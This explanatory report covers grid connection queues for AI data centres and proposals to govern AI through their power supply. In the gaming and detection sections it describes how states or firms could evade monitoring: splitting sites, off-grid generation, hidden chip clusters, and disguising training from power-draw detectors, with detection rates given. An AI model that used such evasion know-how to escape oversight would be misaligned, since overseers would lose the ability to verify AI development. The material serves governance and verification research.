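# Reserving and registering grid power for large AI data centres: speculative claims, connection queues and the design of governance schemes

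## How large data centres get electricity, and why AI governance looks at it

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses large computer systems. The biggest ones planned for artificial intelligence (AI) will draw as much electricity as a city, and most will take it from the public grid. Connecting one can take years, because the grid company has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the extra demand and often has to build new ones first. In the meantime, the project waits in a connection queue, the list of projects that have requested a connection or hold an offer of one but do not yet draw power.

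Places in these queues have become scarce and valuable. Some AI governance proposals would use that scarcity by having a government register large facilities, reserve grid capacity for the ones it approves, or attach conditions to a connection. Under any such scheme, people would ask for capacity they might never use, a problem electricity regulators already know well. It is hard to understand why they do this without knowing roughly how a facility gets connected.

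### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the amount it consumes over a period. For large sites, power is usually measured in megawatts (MW) and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 1 MW for one hour consumes 1 MWh, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, eight advanced AI chips that trained a model for eight hours drew about 7.9 kilowatts (thousandths of a megawatt) and consumed 62 kilowatt-hours.

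Grid connections are sized mainly by power. A developer requests a connection in megawatts because lines and transformers have to cope with the site's highest draw, however briefly it lasts.

The largest new data centres have capacities of 100 to 1,000 MW, which the Congressional Research Service equates to the needs of 80,000 to 800,000 American homes. It also cites an estimate that training one large AI model consumed 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to power San Francisco for three days. The city therefore draws about 700 MW on average, less than a 1,000 MW campus would at full load. A 300 MW site at full load would use 50 gigawatt-hours in a week. Peak demand in Great Britain was 45 GW in 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper from the British energy regulator, Ofgem. The largest data centre project in the British queue has a contract for 1.5 GW, more than 3 per cent of that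 peak.

### One project, from application to first power

A large load is a single electricity user big enough to need its own grid study. The threshold varies by place. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 MW in an Oregon law and 75 MW in a Texan one, both well below the demand of a 300 MW data centre.

Two organisations matter when a developer wants to build a large data centre in New York State: the network owner, which owns the high-voltage lines, and the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid. National Grid, a network owner in the state, set out the steps involved in a March 2026 guide.

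| Step | Who does the main work | Time | Customer's estimated outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talks | Network owner | 1–3 months | Up to $30,000 |
| System impact study | NYISO, with comments from the network owner | 6–12 months | $150,000 deposit |
| Facility study | Network owner, and any other owner whose lines the project affects | 9–15 months | $200,000–500,000 |
| Engineering and construction | Network owner and contractors | 2 years or more | Depends on the upgrades |

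In early talks, the developer names the site, the number of megawatts it wants and its preferred connection point. National Grid gives a rough assessment of the effect on its lines. The assessment does not bind National Grid or reserve any capacity.

The developer then files a formal request with NYISO, which checks it, assigns it to the right network owner and begins the system impact study. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from an American energy non-profit, calls this study the most critical step, because it determines what must be built and who is responsible for it. Engineers start from a computer model of the existing network and the upgrades expected soon. They add the new 300 MW and simulate the flows when the grid is under strain, such as at the summer and winter peaks. If the simulated flows break a reliability standard, the engineers design an upgrade to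 fix the problem, which on a congested grid may be far from the site. The facility study turns the result into a scope of works, with a timetable and a cost estimate. The final bill may still come out 30 per cent above the estimate or 15 per cent below it.

After each study, the developer decides whether to continue. The grid company has less freedom, because utilities have a basic obligation to serve demand, as Powell and colleagues note. The developer usually receives a list of upgrades with a price and a date. The studies don't establish whether enough power stations exist to supply the site, which is left to markets or separate planning exercises.

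If the developer still wants the connection, the two sides sign a contract, called an interconnection agreement in the United States. In Britain, the developer enters the contract by accepting a connection offer. To qualify for an offer, a demand project (one that consumes power) only has to show that it is ready, either by holding sufficient land rights or by having applied for a Development Consent Order, a national form of planning permission, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

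The contract usually requires the developer to lodge security, which is money or a guarantee that it gets back if it completes the project and forfeits if it does not. New York customers also pay about 10 per cent of the expected connection cost before detailed engineering begins. Texas adds a milestone, which is a deadline for showing progress, and a customer that misses it can lose its place in the queue. ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of Texas, describes the version that took effect in December 2025 in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). Once the studies are complete, the customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, lodge the security and tell the network owner to start building. If the customer misses that deadline, ERCOT may begin to cancel the project.

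Construction is often the longest part. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) cites one utility in the American Midwest that allows 6 to 18 months for planning and study, then 18 to 60 months for any work that needs a line extension. In the New York figures, the shortest times for each step add up to three years and four months.

A site needs further approval before energisation, the point at which it can first draw power. In Texas, the site must already be in the live grid model of the operator, ERCOT, and its measuring equipment must work. If a grid upgrade is unfinished, ERCOT can approve only part of the load, for example 100 MW of 300 MW, and hold back the rest until the upgrade is in service.

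The same sequence occurs elsewhere, with different organisations and timescales. In California, utilities lead on connecting demand, while the state's grid operator, CAISO, leads on connecting power plants, according to CAISO's *Large Loads Interconnection and Energization* (2026). A presentation for ESIG, an association of grid engineers, gives study times of 3 to 24 months, depending on the type of utility.

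### Firm and non-firm connections

All of this assumes a firm connection, which supplies power at all times. To provide one, the utility works out what the new load needs in every hour of the year and builds whatever is missing. With a non-firm connection, the grid company may reduce the customer's supply when the grid is short of capacity. The customer accepts this in return for an earlier connection date or a lower bill, because the grid company can connect the site before the upgrades are ready or skip some of them.

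American power plants have long had a choice of this kind, but large consumers mostly have not. Kahrl and Frick describe several attempts to give them one. In their example, which is the size used here, a 300 MW load with 250 MW of generation behind its connection point might agree to cuts of up to 50 MW, because it could run the rest from its own plant. This shifts risk to other customers, because if the plant fails and the data centre keeps running, the grid must suddenly supply up to 300 MW when its operator had planned for 50.

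Some developers do not want to wait for a grid connection, so they generate power on their own site, which is called behind-the-meter generation. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) reports a recent rise in interest in connecting to the British gas network, with about 117 active cases ranging from first enquiries to formal applications. Ofgem understands that the main cause is data centres seeking to operate before their electricity connection arrives.

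### Why planners count projects that may never exist

A data centre takes six to twelve months to design and build, according to Powell and colleagues, while the transmission lines to serve it typically take five to ten years. A network company that waited for the developer to start building would deliver the power years late, so it has to begin work on the lines while the project is still an application. At that stage, even the developer may not know whether the project will go ahead.

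Planners have to judge how much weight to give an application. The longer they wait before counting a project, the more certain they can be of it, but the less time they have to build. In a survey of 24 utilities cited by Powell and colleagues, 10 included the full requested capacity of data centres in their demand forecasts, 8 included a reduced figure and 6 left the requests out. Kahrl and Frick reproduce the weights that California's energy commission proposed for its 2025 forecast. In the middle case, a 300 MW project would count as 210 MW with a signed service agreement, 99 MW with an active application and nothing at the inquiry stage. Such weights reduce the average error across many projects, but planners cannot use them to predict whether a particular substation will have a customer.

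Projects also affect one another's studies. If a substation has 400 MW to spare and two applicants each ask for 300 MW, the one the engineers count first can use the existing equipment, and the other has to wait for an upgrade. If the first later drops out, the engineers have to study the second again, and the upgrade may turn out to be unnecessary. In Texas, a project that has finished its studies, signed its agreements and lodged its security formally becomes a "must-study" load, which studies of other nearby projects have to include. ERCOT gives the arrival of a must-study load nearby as a common reason for repeating a study.

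A project's place in the queue therefore matters a great deal, and Britain historically assigned places in order of arrival. IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections to the UK electricity grid*, a news article from a British engineering institution, links this first-come, first-served rule and its long waits to speculative booking by developers. An early place is worth money even to someone who will never build, because land rises sharply in value once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Ofgem describes the place as an option to develop a project with no obligation to do so. Some firms specialise in "powered land", which means they secure a site, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package to someone else. Such a firm may hold several places and need to sell only one or two to make a sufficient return.

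The option is also cheap. The developer of the 300 MW site could complete all three preliminary steps for $680,000 or less, according to the New York estimates. Ofgem puts the average capital cost of a data centre at £9.5 million per megawatt, and at that rate the same site would cost about £2.85 billion.

Developers who intend to build also have reasons to submit more than one request. One told a reporter that he sells space two or three years before a facility is finished, while upgrades and connection may take five to seven years or longer. Developers therefore have an incentive to apply in several regions and build wherever power is available first, which Powell and colleagues call rational. They also report some analysts' estimates that requests outnumber the data centres that will eventually exist by as much as ten to one. That ratio is the top of a wide range, and nobody can check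 it until the projects have connected or been dropped.

### Reservation, registration and three kinds of doubtful project

A reservation is a right to future grid capacity that someone holds before using it. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* proposes reservations for projects of national importance. Registration is an entry in an official record of a facility, its owner and its power capacity, and by itself it gives no right to power. If a state energy office lists the 300 MW site in a public database, the developer is no closer to a grid connection. The difference can blur in practice, because companies that suspect a government will later allocate capacity according to the register have a reason to register early and exaggerate the capacity they need.

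The requests that clog a queue also differ in kind:

- A speculative claim is a request that someone makes to keep an option open or to sell the position, without a firm intention to build. A land company that obtains an offer for 300 MW on an empty field, has no tenant and advertises the field for sale is making one.
- A strategic claim aims to influence rivals, regulators or a future allocation, whether or not the claimant will use the power. A cloud company that needs 300 MW might declare 600 MW because it expects a government to ration capacity in proportion to declared plans.
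- A non-viable project is unlikely to reach energisation whatever its developer intends. A firm may have a customer and every intention of building, and still have chosen a site that will never get planning permission.

Official usage is looser than this. Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible end user, or if its developer does not appear to have a credible intention and capability to finish it. That includes some sincere developers who appear to lack the capability. Powell and colleagues use the word for requests that developers file to obtain information. The three seem worth keeping apart because they probably respond to different remedies. Forfeitable security makes it more expensive to hold an option. It is much less effective against a developer who has misjudged what the planning authority will approve, and a rich company that gains by delaying a rival may treat it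 as a cost of business.

### Compute governance and the grid

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development through the hardware it runs on ("compute" is the field's term for computing power). A government that wants to know who is training the most capable models, or to impose safety conditions on them, will struggle to do so through software, because people can copy and move it unnoticed. Training a leading model also takes very large numbers of chips working together. Chips are physical objects, so a regulator can in principle count them, find out who holds them and make access to them conditional. Much of the work on this idea has concerned the chips themselves, particularly their sale and export.

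Electricity attracts attention as a second point of control because large sites are visible, metered and slow to build. A developer cannot get hundreds of megawatts from the grid without telling the network company where the site is, how much power it will draw and when. Grid operators also monitor sites after they connect. ERCOT, for example, checks that large loads stay within their limits. Governments often know far less. When the US Energy Information Administration piloted a survey of energy use at 50 data centres, it received nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Years can pass between the first application and the first power, and in that time the developer has to return to the grid company for a study, a contract and permission to energise. A government could add requirements at each of these steps, before any chip on the site is running.

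## Proposals to govern AI through the power supply of data centres

The idea of governing AI through electricity grew out of the broader argument for controlling chips, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Electricity is mainly relevant to one part of that argument, the claim that officials can detect large clusters of chips. At the time, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and needed up to dozens of megawatts.

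Later proposals use electricity in different ways. Several treat heavy electricity use as a possible sign of a hidden data centre. A bill in the US Congress uses megawatts to decide which sites a construction ban would cover. A US executive order, since revoked, offered developers land and help connecting to the grid if they accepted security conditions.

### Who would have to apply, and on what terms

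Three texts are detailed enough to compare. In January 2025, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, the executive order that offered federal land to AI developers. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that far exceeds human ability. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

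The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| | 2025 executive order | MIRI's draft treaty | US moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers or applies | Companies that want to lease a federal site | Governments, for every covered cluster of chips in their territory | Nobody; the Energy Secretary reports on each AI data centre every quarter |
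| Threshold | Able to train a model at or near the state of the art; no figure in megawatts | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Over 20 MW, with high-power racks or liquid cooling; or any size, if used for AI "at scale" |
| Main conditions | Security standards, model evaluations, disclosure of investors, new clean power | Chips in declared and monitored sites; no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | No building or upgrading until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres |
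| Sanction | Penalties left to later rules on hardware security | Economic sanctions and visa bans; disabling the chips if a country persists | Future permits may depend on compliance; no fine |

The executive order told the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and to lease them through a competitive process. The American Public Power Association described the planned data centres as gigawatt-scale. Bidders had to set out their financing, construction schedule, planned AI training and security measures. Winners would have had to protect their model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) to standards chosen by the government. They would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing AI, to support research on the models they developed or ran at the site and evaluations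 of them.

The order was less forceful on the grid. It required the Energy Secretary to collect data on spare capacity from grid companies and list underused connection points. The Secretary would then work with the companies near each chosen site to identify the upgrades needed to connect it by the end of 2027. Winning developers would have had better information than others and help from an official, but the order did not reserve any grid capacity for them.

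President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of part of the US legal code. This was five months before the target date for starting construction. The replacement, the *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, required the Commerce Secretary to arrange financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

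MIRI's draft treaty is far stricter. Each government would submit, within 120 days, a register of the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

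The treaty would use electricity consumption as a supplementary way to find clusters that a government has left off its register. Inspectors would visit sites with unusually high consumption, and might check every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody had turned it into a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

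Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international control of AI, including MIRI's, and found power monitoring in five of them. They also identify cutting the power as a last resort. Once a country has gathered its chips into a few known buildings, the supply to each building can be cut from a single point, even if every subtler check on the chips has failed.

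The moratorium bill draws on public appeals to slow AI development. Its opening findings quote a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. The findings also cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in 2026 that they would support a slowdown if others joined it. But the bill would stop data centre construction rather than AI development, so it would block a site meant only to run finished models, while companies with existing data centres could go on training in them. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders nevertheless presented the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity.

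Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

No published scheme appears to reserve grid capacity for developers on condition that they accept AI safety rules. The executive order came closest, but its safety terms were conditions of the land lease. The policies Koopmanschap and Barten collected from their eight proposals range from chip tracking to whistleblower protection, but none reserves grid capacity. Britain's plans to reserve capacity for nationally important projects, such as those in its AI Growth Zones, are mainly industrial policy. Anyone who wants to tie grid reservations to safety rules will have to draw on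 separate policies for each, and will have no direct evidence of how companies respond to the combination.

### How much training a megawatt buys

A threshold in megawatts is useful for AI governance only if it corresponds to some level of training. The first step in converting power to training is to estimate how many chips a site can run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of its server's power. At that rate, 100 MW supplies about 77,000 H100s. The true number would be somewhat lower because cooling uses part of a site's power.

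The second step is speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, and reach half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the site's total is:

77,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

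With 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, the result would be about 3 × 10²⁶. The table uses the 8-bit figure.

| Site power | H100s | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kW | 16 | 1.2 × 10²³ | The draft treaty's threshold for registration |
| 1 MW | 770 | 6 × 10²⁴ | More than the 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model |
| 20 MW | 15,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The moratorium bill's threshold |
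| 100 MW | 77,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | |
| 1,000 MW | 770,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | Above every training limit in the eight proposals |

A 100 MW threshold would cover only very large projects. A company could stay below it and still train a model with a hundred times the computation of DeepSeek-R1. The threshold would be almost useless for enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A 100 MW site would pass that limit in under four hours, and a site drawing about 170 kW could reach it in 90 days.

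Controls on power supply are better suited to proposals with looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. These limits are in FLOP, operations per second or numbers of chips, and none are in megawatts. Two of the four, from Miotti and colleagues and from Aguirre, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the H100's efficiency, a company would need about 170 MW to do that much training in 90 days. Aguirre would also prohibit systems faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW.

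Grid companies already examine sites of this size. Oregon and Texas laws define a large load as 20 MW and 75 MW respectively. Over 90 days, sites of those sizes using H100 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are more efficient, so a new site of the same size could probably do more. A government that cares only about the largest training runs could start from the records grid companies already keep.

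### How companies and governments might game the rules

None of these schemes has run long enough to show how people would game it. The available evidence consists of clauses that drafters wrote because they expected evasion, and behaviour that people already engage in for other reasons. Some of the strategic claims below have neither kind of evidence and are only inferences from the incentives.

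The moratorium bill and MIRI's draft treaty both have rules to prevent anyone from splitting a site to stay under a threshold. The bill counts adjoining or connected sites as one data centre if the same company controls them. The treaty counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work on a task together, or if the data links between them exceed a set speed. It also forbids governments from breaking up clusters, and owners from rotating chips between sites, to avoid monitoring.

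The bill is easier to get around. A company could avoid the 20 MW test by building 15 MW in each of four towns, far enough apart that the sites would not be considered connected. The sites might still count as AI data centres under the clause on AI "at scale", but the bill does not define that phrase. The gain from splitting depends on how well a company can train one model across distant sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that progress in such training could make AI computing harder to detect. It is still an inference that companies would split sites to avoid an AI rule.

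Developers already turn to behind-the-meter generation, though mostly to get power sooner, as the rise in British enquiries about gas connections suggests. Presumably, some would also use it to avoid oversight. Koopmanschap and Barten regard off-grid power as a fairly easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation may make off-grid power look normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could also use them to power a very large cluster in secret.

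Whether a data centre can avoid a rule by generating its own power depends on what the rule is attached to. A condition in a grid connection agreement does not bind a site that never connects. The moratorium bill applies to a site's rated capacity or peak load, whatever the source of the power, so using a gas turbine would not exempt the site.

An international register gives states a reason to hide capacity, and there is already some evidence of hidden chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this data, expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. These estimates are rough, and nobody has shown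 that a government has built a secret data centre with such chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 13 to 130 MW.

A state might also overstate its capacity, although this is only an inference. It would have a motive if a later agreement set national allowances in proportion to registered capacity, or if it wanted rivals to think it was further ahead. Under MIRI's draft, a state would find it hard to register chips that do not exist, because inspectors could compare serial numbers with the machines in the building. It could exaggerate its future power capacity much more easily, for example by registering a 300 MW site that consists of a field and a grid contract. Other countries would struggle to prove that it did not intend to build.

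Companies would face a similar temptation to inflate their declarations if a government announced a cap on AI capacity and let each company keep what it had declared. It is also an inference that they would do so. The nearest evidence is the duplicate requests in American queues, but developers seem to file those mainly to get power faster. The moratorium bill leaves less room for the tactic because it would stop projects under construction as well as new ones. A company would gain by finishing a data centre before the law took effect, but not by declaring one.

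The most speculative possibility here is that a company might reserve power to deny it to a rival. This would work best at a substation with room for only one large project. The executive order required officials choosing between bidders to consider whether an applicant already held a federal site, and to consult the Attorney General about the effect on competition. These provisions suggest that the drafters worried about a few companies dominating, but they aren't evidence that any company has tried to block another by reserving power.

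### Is power a good enough measure of AI?

A regulator may not learn much about AI even from honest declarations in megawatts. One objection is that power use does not distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model for its users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes their absolute power needs as comparable. A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly data it resembles a steady industrial load. The objection matters most for rules that limit training, and matters little for the moratorium bill, which covers both.

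One reply is to measure power draw more often. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggested that inspectors might use power draw to tell whether a site is developing AI or deploying it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) worked out how they could do this with a single meter for a whole facility.

The method used by Kimpson and colleagues relies on a regular cycle in the power use of training runs. All the chips in a large run calculate together, drawing a lot of power, then exchange results, drawing less, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because user requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing. The frequency of a training run's cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. They therefore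 used an algorithm, developed for sonar and the search for gravitational waves, that tracks the frequency as it changes.

In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. When the operator did try, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise roughly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result, and in the worst case nearly quadrupled it.

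This is a promising answer to the objection, but it has not yet been tested on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues generated all their power data from a model. The method also needs at least two meter readings a second, so half-hourly consumption records would be no use. It detects a regular cycle in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle can cause a false positive.

Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a fast probe around a chip's supply cables and told training apart from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) builds on that approach. The detectors it tests include one that checks whether five seconds of current come from AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. An inspector would need access to the hardware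 to use such a probe. Grid companies do not have that access, and an operator may refuse it.

A broader objection is that many large users of electricity have nothing to do with AI. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW and individual capacities of up to 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load cannot by itself identify an AI facility.

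Regulators can identify AI data centres by using power as a first filter and then checking a site's equipment. Under the moratorium bill, a site over 20 MW counts as an AI data centre if it can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or if it cools its hardware with liquid. Two standard servers, each with eight H100s, together draw 20.4 kW at their rated power, so a rack that can power both would meet the threshold. The test would exclude a smelter but would probably include a large scientific supercomputer.

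Satellite images can help find undeclared data centres. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and none below it. They caution that their figure for the smallest detectable site depends on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

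The last objection is that chips keep improving, so a fixed number of megawatts buys more training every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that continues, a training run that needs 20 MW now will need less than 8 MW in two years and about 2 MW in five. Better algorithms reduce the power needed further, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation.

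The moratorium bill's threshold is fixed at 20 MW, but legislators could write thresholds that change over time. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which it would need the governing council's approval. The 2025 executive order defined a frontier data centre by the state of the art at any given time. That definition does not go out of date, but it is harder to apply than a number.

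The seriousness of this erosion depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed threshold may last quite well if the aim is to watch the most advanced developers, because they have used more efficient chips to train bigger models rather than to save power. The largest new sites need hundreds of megawatts, compared with dozens in 2024. But to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of AI capability, the threshold has to keep falling, and power use soon stops being a useful way to identify AI sites. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, and the United States has millions of ordinary commercial customers of that kind. At the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, chip tracking and informants.

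## Power plant connection queues in the United States and Britain

Power plant developers were filling connection queues with doubtful projects long before data centres did. A new solar farm, gas plant or battery needs a connection to deliver its electricity, so it goes through much the same studies and contracts as a large load. American records of these requests go back to 2000. Regulators in the United States and Britain have recently rewritten their rules to clear the backlog, and the results give some idea of which remedies work.

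### How the American queue filled up

*Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) dates the current American connection process to 2003, when the grid had fewer and larger power plants. Developers joined the queue when they liked, and grid operators generally studied requests in order of arrival.

Joining the connection queue was cheap at PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and South. Between 2008 and 2020, the developer of a 20 MW project, the median size there, paid deposits of $12,000, $10,000 and $50,000 for the three connection studies. A developer that withdrew lost 10 per cent of its deposit plus the cost of any work already done. Developers also needed land, but an option to lease a field was usually enough.

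Under these rules, it made sense for developers to apply before committing to a project. A developer couldn't know what a connection would cost until the studies came back, so it might apply at several sites and keep the cheapest. *Order No. 2023*, a law journal article, reports that grid companies complained of developers "squatting" on several requests when they meant to pursue only one.

Withdrawals force new studies, as they do among large loads, and can also shift costs onto the remaining projects. Suppose three 100 MW plants would together overload a line and share the $30 million cost of upgrading it. If one withdraws and the other two would still overload the line, each owes $15 million instead of $10 million. That increase may cause a second plant to withdraw, leaving the last to pay the full $30 million. If the line can carry the output of two plants, the upgrade is unnecessary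 and they owe nothing.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tracks what becomes of these requests in its annual *Queued Up* survey. According to the American Public Power Association, the 2026 edition covers seven regional grid operators and 50 other grid areas, which together have about 98 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020, 13 per cent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 per cent had withdrawn. The lab excludes later requests from these figures because many have no outcome yet. More than 40 per cent of projects that signed a connection agreement later withdrew.

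These figures include speculative requests, non-viable projects and sound projects that received an unaffordable bill, so the speculative share is below three-quarters. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), the previous edition, also lacked the year of withdrawal for about half of the withdrawn requests.

### Faster studies or higher fees?

The most detailed analysis of an American queue is *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* by Johnston, Liu and Yang (2026). They collected 7,492 engineering studies by hand, covering all 4,174 requests to connect generation to PJM's grid from 2008 to 2020.

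The third and last study was supposed to take six months, but the median wait was 15 months, and one project in ten waited 36 months or more. The median connection cost was $50,000 per MW, and the 90th percentile was $400,000 per MW, about a quarter of the cost of building a wind or solar farm. Many projects withdrew within two months of receiving a study. A cost estimate above $100,000 per MW in the second study raised the chance of withdrawal by about 17 percentage points, from an average of 47 per cent.

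Longer queues also slowed projects down. When the number of projects ahead rose by 10 per cent, a project's chance of receiving its second study in a given quarter fell by 2.7 per cent, and its chance of receiving the third fell by 12.7 per cent.

Johnston and colleagues found much less evidence that withdrawals push costs onto other projects. When members of a group sharing an upgrade withdrew, the remaining projects' costs did not change by a statistically significant amount. The test used only 206 observations but was precise enough to rule out large average increases. They think PJM's cost-sharing rules probably explain the result, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. Even with an average change near zero, a few projects could have had much higher bills and others lower ones.

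They then built a model to test reforms. In the model, a developer decides whether to pay to enter the queue, and after each study whether to stay. It weighs the expected profit from finishing against the cost of waiting, which they estimate at $3,400 per MW per quarter before the second study and $1,400 before the third. Each quarter, the project also has about a 3 per cent chance of failing for outside reasons, such as local opposition. Developers' decisions depend on how long they expect the queue to be, and also determine its length, so the researchers solve the model for a point where the expected and actual lengths match.

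The table shows the results for projects that entered from 2012 to 2020. In the second row, a project's chance of receiving a study each quarter rises by half. The fees are close to those PJM is considering.

| Simulated policy | Capacity entering (GW) | Capacity completed (GW) | Average time in queue (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 263.5 | 60.2 | 10.0 |
| Studies arrive 50% faster | 267.8 | 78.6 | 8.0 |
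| $20,000 per MW entry fee, never refunded | 261.7 | 59.9 | 10.0 |
| Same fee, refunded on completion | 262.0 | 60.5 | 10.0 |
| Same fee, with all the money shared among completed projects | 262.9 | 62.1 | 10.1 |

Faster studies increased completed capacity by almost a third. Raising the refundable fee to $50,000 per MW increased it by only 1.2 per cent, because fees mostly deter small, marginal projects that would have left the queue quickly anyway. The projects that stay longest hold up the others, but they tend to be the most valuable, so their developers pay the fee.

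This result suggests that a deposit alone will not clear a queue, but it seems sensitive to modelling choices. An earlier draft by Johnston and colleagues, from August 2024, concluded that an entry fee could increase completed capacity by reducing congestion. The model also assumes that developers know basics such as their project's size and fuel when they enter the queue, but learn how good the project is only afterwards. An entry fee in the model therefore cannot deter developers who know from the start that they will probably never build, although a fee against speculative claims is aimed at them. The simulations may understate the effect of fees where such developers exist.

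### FERC Order 2023

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid, approved Order No. 2023 in July 2023. It replaced one-by-one studies with cluster studies, in which the grid operator studies a group of requests together. Members of a group share the cost of upgrades in proportion to their effect on the grid (FERC, 2024). Position within the group matters much less, so applicants gain less by applying a few weeks before a rival.

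The order also made it more expensive to enter and to stay:

- The developer must control 90 per cent of the land it needs when it applies, according to Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023’s Implications for Interconnection Reform*. It can't normally pay a deposit instead, and it can't use the same land to support several requests unless the site is big enough for all of them.
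- It pays a non-refundable $5,000 and a study deposit of $55,000 to $250,000, depending on size, as K&L Gates' *Order No 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023) sets out.
- Further deposits rise to 10 per cent of the project's share of upgrade costs before the last study, and another deposit of 20 per cent is due at signing, according to Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms*. A 100 MW project with a $10 million share would have to put up $1 million and then $2 million.
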